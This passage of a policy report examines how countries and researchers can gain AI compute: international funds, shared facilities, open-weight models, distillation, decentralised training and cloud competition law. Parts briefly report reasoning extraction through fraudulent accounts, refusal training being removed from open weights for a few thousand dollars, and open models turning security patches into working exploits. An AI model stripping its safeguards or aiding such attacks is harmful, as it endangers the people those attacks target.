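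There is little good evidence on how much difference these programmes make. The European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's AI spending in 2024, before the AI Factories opened. It found that investment targets were vague and that EU-funded facilities such as testing centres had been slow to start operating. Tarry Singh notes that IndiaAI had promised to publish a report "next quarter" on how much its chips were used, but had not done so by July 2026.

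Governments could use their own application records to estimate what difference computing time makes. Unlike Bianchini and colleagues, IndiaAI's committee knows who applied for computing time and didn't get it. If it scored each proposal, it could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below, who should be about equally promising, and see what each group had published or built two years later. The chips have already been paid for in most cases, so the comparison would add little cost.

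## International funds and shared facilities

Researchers in India can apply to the country's public computing programme, but most countries have nothing similar. Several international proposals would help researchers in those countries, either directly or by spreading computing hardware among more countries. The proposals differ in who pays, who owns the chips, who chooses the users and what happens if a donor withdraws.

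| Design | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the users | What holds a donor to its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that buys computing time | Governments, foundations, perhaps companies | Cloud companies or local centres | The fund's board, with expert reviewers | Little, unless pledges are legally binding |
| Jointly owned facility, like CERN | Member states | An international organisation | Scientific committees | A treaty, though members can leave |
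| Coalition of allies | Mostly companies and their investors | Mostly the same companies | The owners, within export rules | Self-interest |
| Benefit sharing | Frontier developers or their governments | Usually the supplier | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever the other side can withhold |

### A Gavi for computing time

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has pooled money from governments and foundations since 2000 to buy vaccines for poorer countries. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft paper from the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, proposes doing the same for AI. The institute's director, Fabro Steibel, explained the division of work at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group would raise the money and account for it, another would decide what to buy, and a third would distribute the purchases.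 Recipient countries would pay part of the cost, and their share would rise as they grew richer. The alliance would also set up regional hubs to train people.

Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official at the session, thought countries could bargain better by buying together than alone. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI replied that unequal access wasn't the only problem, because "everyone needs more". That is a fair point, although OpenAI is itself among the largest customers for computing power.

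UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a similar plan in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and focus on countries with almost no AI capacity. Within two to four years, it would help some of them acquire basic computing equipment, trained staff, local datasets and a national strategy. Donors, UN bodies and recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

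In New Delhi, Guterres asked for the full $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The hyperscalers and SpaceX together spend that much in about 26 hours. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that in July he was still preparing recommendations for the fund, though more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a related network. The fund was still a proposal in late November, according to allAfrica (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

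Guterres suggests, among other options, that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion in transactions. He points to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. But France, its main backer, made the charge compulsory, while a platform could stop donating after a bad quarter.

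Companies could also give computing credits, which the UN would match to countries that wanted them. A cloud company would probably find this easier than giving cash. It would also keep the machines and could decline to renew the credits.

### Where the vaccine comparison fails

Nobody knows how many chip-hours a country needs, whereas a health ministry knows how many doses of measles vaccine a child needs. The amount of compute needed also keeps changing. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), an Oxford white paper, notes that a given AI capability takes less compute over time, while the most advanced models take exponentially more. Measles vaccination protects a child for years, but a chip-hour can be used only once. The dataset or model that a researcher makes with it can last only if she finishes the project and other people can access the result.

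Gavi also has far more influence over its suppliers than a compute fund would. Steibel said Gavi accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. Manufacturers can plan factories around orders of that size, and the price of a common five-in-one vaccine fell from about $3 a dose in 2010 to under $1 by 2017. If a compute fund spent $1 billion a year, that would equal 0.1% of the largest companies' capital spending. The fund could negotiate a bulk discount with a cloud company but could hardly persuade TSMC to build another factory.

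COVAX, the scheme that Gavi helped to run during the Covid-19 pandemic, may be a closer parallel, because it had to buy during a shortage. Rich countries had already reserved much of the supply, and in March 2021 India restricted exports from the factory COVAX relied on most. By the end of that year, COVAX had delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had aimed for. A compute fund would face the same two problems today, since large developers sign contracts for years of supply and the American government can refuse export licences.

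Gavi's bonds are harder to copy than they look. They depend on legally binding pledges from donor governments that last 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so Gavi gets the money at once. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding. ITS Rio suggests "compute bonds", and Guterres thinks a version for AI would suit data centres in particular.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and that owners replace them every three to six years. Suppose donors finance a $1 billion data centre with equal payments over 15 years. After five years they have made only a third of the payments, but about $800 million of equipment already needs replacing. It makes more sense to use long-term bonds for buildings, power lines and training, and to pay for the computing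 itself from a yearly budget.

The binding pledges are still worth copying, because researchers can't plan a three-year project around a donation that may end after one. Gavi also pays for what vaccines depend on, such as refrigerators and health systems, and that practice is worth copying too. Shikoh Gitau, the Kenyan executive who estimated Africa's need for compute, once worked for the African Development Bank. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she told the New Delhi session on compute that the bank would buy computers and find three years later that nobody had ever switched them on. She expects the same to happen with AI chips in countries that lack power, data or trained people, and advises governments to put those in place first.

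### The price of 1,000 projects

Suppose a fund gave 1,000 researchers what the linguist in Lucknow wanted, eight H100s for 60 days each. They would need

1,000 × 8 × 1,440 hours = 11.5 million chip-hours

or about 1,300 chips running all year. At the price that India's programme listed in March 2026, before subsidy, this would cost roughly $18 million. At $2 an hour, close to the world average that Indian officials implied in February, it would cost $23 million. If the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 came on top of that, the bill would be $30 million.

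The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. A $3 billion fund split equally among them would give each about $33 million. That would pay for 1,000 such projects once, with little left for teachers, datasets or electricity. Small islands would need far fewer projects, and many researchers could manage with one chip instead of eight.

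There are few estimates of need, and better ones would help. The working report that Saurabh Garg launched in New Delhi is titled *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, according to NeGD. Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* lists the methods put forward at the launch: pooling demand across countries, subsidising access, sharing regional facilities and using public or charitable money to cover the early risks. It gives no estimate of the hours required. Gitau's figure of 2.5 million hours a year for Africa comes from her own company's index.

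Her figure would cover only 217 projects the size of the linguist's, which seems very few for a continent of about 1.5 billion people. The figure is more useful as a first order than as a measure of what Africans could do with compute.

Commercial supply in Africa may soon be much larger than that. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans to install 12,000 Nvidia chips, according to the World Economic Forum. Running all year, they could supply 105 million chip-hours, 42 times Gitau's figure. If Cassava installs even a fraction of them, an international fund could spend its money in Africa by renting chips there instead of building a data centre. But the chips will help few universities if Cassava charges more than universities can afford.

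### Pledges and payments

The firm commitments to compute are small. At the 2025 session on a Gavi for AI, O'Beirne announced $10 million from Canada's development research centre, working with Britain's foreign ministry, for an "equal compute network". If all of it were spent on chip-hours at $2 each, it would cover Gitau's estimate for two years.

Current AI is much larger, with $400 million in pledges, and it set out to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The pledge total doesn't show how much donors have paid, and not all of the money is for compute. The founder, Martin Tisné, wants more money for data and for the small open-source programs that AI developers depend on, many of them maintained by volunteers.

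The largest promise is a $60 billion African AI fund, announced at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. In his financing report, Guterres warned that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. He also found that even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, recent international promises might still miss 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

Guterres recommends the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model, because it pays countries as they meet agreed targets. It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. But Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026) reports that donors had pledged $11.85 billion of the $18 billion the fund needed for 2026 to 2028, and that nine of its ten leading donors had reduced their pledges. According to the Global Fund, many of the pledges also need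 approval from national legislatures.

A new AI fund would ask the same governments for money. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid contributions to the UN and a sharp fall in aid. A compute fund would also have no record to show donors, whereas the Global Fund can cite an estimated 70 million lives saved. Vilas Dhar, the foundation president who compared AI diffusion to trickle-down economics, asked in New Delhi whether countries should put compute ahead of basic needs such as energy. A few million dollars for researchers is fairly easy to defend against this objection, but billions for data centres would be harder, at least until some smaller projects had produced results.

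### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 because no European country wanted to pay for the largest accelerators alone. Its members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, the organisation owns the machines, and scientific committees choose the experiments. Members can leave after giving notice, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

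"CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that trains frontier models, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) used the phrase for a much more modest idea, a global repository that would make compute more readily available to researchers, alongside rules for sharing data across borders.

Europe already has a jointly owned machine of roughly this kind. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with nearly 12,000 AMD chips, belongs to the European Union's supercomputing body, which allocates half of its time. Eleven countries divide the other half according to what each paid. This gives Estonia regular use of a machine it would be unlikely to buy by itself. A country that can't pay gets no share, so a version for poorer countries would need donors to buy shares for them.

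Computer chips become outdated much faster than particle accelerators. CERN's largest accelerator started up in 2008 and is still unmatched, but a computing facility would have to replace most of its equipment within six years and buy it from the same few American designers. Slow decisions are therefore damaging. In June 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting gigafactories. By December, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report, Abilene was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while the Commission was still preparing a formal call for proposals.

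Deciding who can take part could also be difficult. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and a computing facility that served large Chinese companies might need American licences for its next chips. Many legal questions remain unsettled, and Manifund's *Towards shared AI compute infrastructure*, a request for funding, proposes to start with a policy brief on a legal framework for shared facilities.

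### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and Tawil want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that would build most of the world's AI data centres. Canada could offer hydroelectric power, Australia solar power, and Norway and other countries investment capital. Japan and the Netherlands make the equipment that chip factories need. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

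Members would speed up approval of one another's investments, recognise one another's safety tests and agree on security standards for data centres. The United States could then favour members in its export rules. The proposal resembles the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, except that the United States would negotiate the terms with its allies. Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the Biden administration drew up that rule, so he knows the policy well but may be inclined to defend it.

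The plan would spread data centres across more countries, but it would do less to spread ownership. Its authors recognise that the same American companies would probably run many of the sites. They argue that hosting still gives a government power, because it can tax and inspect a data centre on its own soil. They think hosting even less than 10% of the world's AI compute would matter if the government could credibly threaten to switch it off. But the United States could respond by withholding replacement chips, which would hurt the host more each year as its equipment aged.

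A loose network is easy to join because members don't have to agree on every aspect of AI policy, but they can also leave easily. If the US government reversed its policy, as it did with the Diffusion Rule, a partner that had built power lines for promised chips would have no claim against anyone. A treaty with guaranteed quotas would offer more protection, but the United States would have less reason to sign it.

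Countries could try to cooperate without the United States. France and the United Arab Emirates are planning a joint data centre project worth more than $30 billion. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the hyperscalers' spending. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated services, where control matters more than cost. A hospital network would be one example.

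The poorest countries get little from either version. They have few chips, power stations or investment funds to contribute, and Carnegie's plan has no provision to buy computing time for them.

### Access in return for safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's development could leave billions of people without real access to its benefits. Under a benefit-sharing agreement, a frontier developer or its government would provide models, computing time or money. In return, the recipient might promise to protect chips from smugglers, keep model weights secure or forbid dangerous uses.

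The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and other members agreed to help them with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The bargain worked partly because several of those countries could have built a bomb. Malawi can't build a frontier AI model, so its promise not to build one would be worth very little to the United States.

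Poorer countries have some things to trade for computing power. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends that countries test them in their own languages. A developer could provide computing time in exchange for such tests and would get a safer product. Gitau has suggested that technology companies provide compute in exchange for African data. This would need clear limits on how the company could use the data, or a government might trade away its citizens' records for a small amount of computing time.

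Buyers can set conditions too. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at a UN summit there in November that the right to cut off a foreign model in an emergency must be "a condition of the sale". President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the safety principles of the Paris Call before they could enter a market. France can make that demand as part of the European Union's large market, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would need to make it together with other countries.

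A recipient also needs protection in case its supplier cuts it off. American officials made Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable, for example. The United States also stopped supplying fuel to India's nuclear reactors at Tarapur, despite agreeing in 1963 to supply them for 30 years. It stopped after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Congress tightened the law.

The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member that has lost its normal supply and meets its safety and inspection rules. Computing time cannot be stored like uranium, but an international body could keep some chips in a country that all sides trusted, with open-weight models ready to run on them. These models would be weaker than the best closed ones, but a clinic that lost access to its usual model overnight could use them the next morning.

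## Open-weight models and training on scattered hardware

A clinic can fall back on an open-weight model only if somebody has published one that is good enough. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on a common index, and anyone could download it for free. Most of the strongest open-weight models came from a few Chinese companies, and an operator needed dozens of data-centre chips to run one.

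### What a download transfers

A hospital in Nairobi could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, and run it on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building. It could train the model further on its own notes, in Swahili as well as English. It could also keep the file indefinitely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the provider can't later change or discontinue a copy that somebody else holds.

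The licence may limit how the hospital uses the model. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted but the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. Under some newer Chinese licences, large commercial users must negotiate a separate agreement, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

The hospital probably won't get the training data. None of the 16 notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, the hospital can't check which medical texts the model learned from, and nobody but the developer can rebuild the model from scratch. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the few models released with such an account. Garrido-Merchán lists "openwashing", advertising a model as open while holding much of it back, among the threats to shared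 AI.

The hospital must also find its own chips. According to Goodman, the US Commerce Department noted in 2024 that access to compute was a major obstacle to innovation with open-weight models. Moonshot alone decides whether to make a next version, which languages it will handle and whether the public can download it.

### How far behind the best open models are

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. To measure its lag, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as much:

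lag = today − first day a closed model reached the open model's score

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. If a new leading open model appeared every 100 days, always 64 days behind on arrival, the average lag would be 64 + 100 ÷ 2 = 114 days, or nearly four months. Launch-day figures therefore understate how far open models lag on average.

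Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag for January to May 2026 comes from a more lenient method. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

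The measured lag also depends on the test, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, whose questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Leading developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released. A hospital with unusual work should probably assume a lag of half a year or more.

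### What it costs to run a free model

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). An operator normally keeps all of them in the chips' memory, even to answer one question. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so with 30% extra space for conversations in progress the operator needs

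2,800 × 1.3 ÷ 80 = 46 chips

or 48 in practice, since servers usually hold eight.

The operator also needs enough chips to handle the traffic. Suppose each user asks 20 questions a day and the model writes 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each, including reasoning that the user doesn't see. If the busiest period has three times the average traffic and each chip produces 500 tokens a second, then

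chips for traffic = users × 20 × 3,000 × 3 ÷ (86,400 × 500)

The table uses a rental price of $2.60 per chip-hour, which is the world average of about $2 plus the price rise of early 2026.

| Users | Chips for memory | Chips for traffic | Chips rented | Cost per hour | Cost per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 1 | 48 | $125 | $900 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 42 | 48 | $125 | $9 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 417 | 424 | $1,100 | $8 |

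The speed of 500 tokens a second is an assumption, and real speeds vary a great deal with the model and software. At half that speed, serving 10,000 users would take 88 chips and cost about $16 per user. The operator could also store each parameter in half a byte, which would cut the minimum to 24 chips but might make the answers slightly worse.

A clinic with 100 staff would thus pay a hundred times as much per person as a university with 10,000 users. Neither has to pay for training if the weights are published, but large operators still have an advantage. The linguist in Lucknow could rent the 48 chips through India's public programme, but she would pass the 5,000 chip-hour limit for automatic approval in just over four days.

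Small users will usually do better buying answers from a company that runs an open-weight model for many customers than running the model themselves. Several companies can offer the same model, which limits what any of them can charge. UK AISI estimated that one long test run would cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' own prices. But Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

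### Why companies publish their weights

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published most of the leading open-weight models. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines have released American ones. The best American model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A Chinese developer that publishes its model weights can reach customers who would never send their data to China. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But Airbnb has paid no Chinese developer for them, so developers need another source of income, such as their own paid services or licences for large users. A shortage of chips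 probably also encourages them to publish, because the models then run on other people's machines.

The Chinese government wants open-weight models to spread. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committee says state funds and subsidised compute help leading developers withstand heavy losses. American companies have commercial motives. Amazon, for example, can rent chips to customers who want to run Ergo.

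A company trailing in closed models can also publish its weights to put pressure on the leaders' prices. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025.

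### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. A million answers of 3,000 tokens each come to 3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the roughly 10 trillion that, according to CNAS, SK Telecom's group used to train the Korean model A.X K1. Distillation can help a model already trained on a huge body of ordinary text solve problems more like the stronger model does, but it uses too little data to replace that training.

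According to the House committee, American investigators have found that major Chinese developers collected answers from American models using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. In October 2026 Anthropic reported such attempts on an industrial scale. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic has since stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which is one way to extract the model's reasoning.

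It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese progress comes from distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also gives distillation as a possible reason for the model's uneven results. But weak results in some areas could equally come from a lack of compute or data.

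If distillation matters a great deal, it will be hard for open models to overtake the closed ones they learn from, and better defences against copying could lengthen the lag. One such defence, hiding a model's reasoning, also makes its answers harder for honest customers to check.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation had begun in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The investigation covered Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

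The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months.

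The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Z.ai was already on the US government's export blacklist, but by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer because of distillation, Zhou reported. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

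The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network needs repairs and updates from its supplier, while Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working if Alibaba disappeared. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China. But they are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss some harmful behaviour.

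How much a ban would hurt users depends on the alternatives. A federal contractor that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo in December 2026 would have lost about 12 weeks of progress in general ability, which many could tolerate. The loss would presumably have been greater before Ergo's release on 1 December.

### If the publishers stop

Companies that have published model weights for years can withhold the weights of their next model. Meta's Llama is the most common base for national AI projects, but in April 2026 the company offered its new Muse Spark only through an API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies can also return to open weights. Mozilla reported in September that a major American developer had done so, and Ergo followed in December.

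If everyone stopped releasing open-weight models, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 15 months behind after another year, assuming closed developers kept improving theirs.

Other organisations could try to take over. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of this size would take

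5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) = 4 million chip-hours

At $2.60 per chip-hour, that is about $10.5 million. The Swiss universities spent more chip-hours than this on Apertus, a much weaker model, so money for the final training run is only part of the problem. A new group would also need good data, skilled staff and many failed experiments, and perhaps a stronger model to learn from. CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Several of them together could probably afford a run on the scale of Kimi K2.5, if they could agree on one model.

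### A release that nobody can recall

A company that sells API access can look for misuse, improve its filters, close an account or withdraw the model. It loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights, as UK AISI stresses. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before release, but users can train the refusals away. The House committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of compute.

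The best current evidence concerns hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that when researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that users had not yet received, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with a closed model or no model at all, but a closed model's developer would have had a chance to notice the misuse.

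Supporters of open release reply that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI found that open models from 2026 were four to seven months behind in cyber ability, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest closed models. But in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A delay also helps only those organisations that can act within it. If open models catch up in five months and a hospital needs eight to replace its vulnerable software, the hospital is in greater danger for three months.

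Defenders benefit from open models as well. Hugging Face, a website that hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a criminal group can change its methods in a week while a hospital can't. Both arguments are plausible, and whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the target. A software company with good engineers can use a new model as quickly as its attackers, but a small clinic has to wait for its suppliers.

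One company's restraint does limited good if a competitor publishes a similar model a month later. That is a reason for shared rules, but the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of models reportedly leaves out open models. Independent testing would do the most good before publication, when a dangerous release can still be stopped. Developers could still publish most models, and delay those with dangerous capabilities until the people at risk have had time to prepare.

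### Training over ordinary internet connections

Even when a model's weights are published, training remains with whoever owns a large data centre. Decentralised training is an attempt to spread training too, by connecting machines in different places.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text and combine their results after every step. A step may take only seconds, so the links between chips must be extremely fast. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for, say, 500 steps. It then sends the changes in its weights to the other sites. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the shared model and start again.

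The time saved is easy to estimate. If each site does H steps of s seconds between exchanges, and must then send B gigabytes over a link that carries w gigabytes a second, then

share of time spent training = H × s ÷ (H × s + B ÷ w)

The changes to a model with 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection needs some 19 minutes to send them. With ten-second training steps, the chips would spend less than 1% of their time training if the sites exchanged changes after every step, but 81% if they did so after every 500. Compressing the changes a hundredfold as well would raise the figure above 99%. But if the sites train their copies of the model separately for too long, the copies learn different things, and averaging them may produce a model worse than any of them.

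In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. A larger run, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026. It had 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. The participants worked through Bittensor, a network that anyone can join and that TAO Daily's *The State of Decentralized AI Training* describes as a set of competitions for the best score. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for such models as

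training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

| Model | Training hardware | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered sites | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times as many |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered sites | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,050 times as many |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Conventional data centres | 5.8 × 10^24 | 86 times as many |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Conventional data centre | 5 × 10^26 | – |

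Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as training INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is nearly fivefold growth a year, though two runs are too few to establish a trend. The compute used in leading developers' training runs grows fourfold a year, so if both rates held, decentralised training would not catch up for decades.

Training on scattered hardware could grow faster if large owners of chips took part. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, six times as many as it took to train Kimi K2.5 and 7% of the total for Grok 4. By one count, India's public programme alone had over 25,000 idle chips, though some were much slower than an H100. Governments pooling chips in this way would have to agree on who pays for them and who controls the finished model's weights.

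Individuals can contribute less than the word "decentralised" suggests. In the DiLoCo method, each site holds the whole model. Training a model with 72 billion parameters can take more than a terabyte of memory, about as much as 15 H100s have in total, so the owner of a gaming computer can't join such a run. Methods that divide a model between machines would let smaller machines take part, but they would have to exchange data much more often. An open network must also check that strangers have done the work they claim. Companies with several data centres can use the same methods to train larger models of their own.

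### Models on phones and laptops

Some models can run without a data centre. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, so it fits on a powerful gaming graphics card. A phone can hold a model with a few billion parameters. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

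Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa already use a small model that diagnoses disease from a photograph of a cassava leaf and works without a phone signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them, so speakers have some control over the data as well as a model they can use.

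The student in Lucknow could use a small model on a laptop to correct her essay without paying a monthly fee or having an account that a company could close. She would need a fairly good laptop, and the model would answer fewer factual questions correctly than ChatGPT and do worse at long, complicated tasks. She would also depend on Google, Alibaba or another large developer for a better version.

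### Do alternatives exist at nearly every layer?

In the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but "working systems exist" everywhere else. They conducted 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, and looked at nearly 30 systems, institutions and standards. This evidence can show that alternatives exist, but not how many people could rely on them.

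The finding holds if one working example per layer is enough. A university can download a model, adapt it with local data and run it on public or rented machines. Its researchers can train a smaller model from scratch, and Covenant-72B shows that they don't need to be in the same place.

Serving a large population is probably a third exception. On the assumptions above for Kimi K3, serving 100 million users would take about 417,000 H100s, 11 times as many chips as India's programme offered. CoreWeave owns enough chips, but frontier developers already rent many of them. The supply of strong open models is also vulnerable, because they come from a handful of companies that could stop publishing them.

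The centre also argues that alternatives don't have to match the frontier. Last year's model may work perfectly well for tasks involving cassava leaves or essays. The argument is weaker for a bank that has to defend itself against people using this year's model.

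## Competition law and rules for fair access to cloud computing

Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, but they all need chips to run it, and a few cloud companies decide which customers get scarce chips first. Competition law can limit how the cloud companies use that power. The measures range from mild ones that help customers leave a cloud company to strong ones that would bar it from owning certain businesses or too much hardware. By December 2026, governments had applied only the milder measures to cloud computing, mostly in Europe.

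An invented case shows how competition law and fair-access rules differ. Cumulus, a large cloud company operating in Europe and America, owns 20% of an AI developer called Alder. In January 2027 Cumulus has 60,000 new chips to rent out. Alder has ordered 60,000 and a rival developer, Birch, has ordered 40,000 at the same price. Cumulus rents all of them to Alder and tells Birch to wait nine months.

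Cumulus gains from doing this if

its stake × the rise in Alder's value > the profit it loses from Birch

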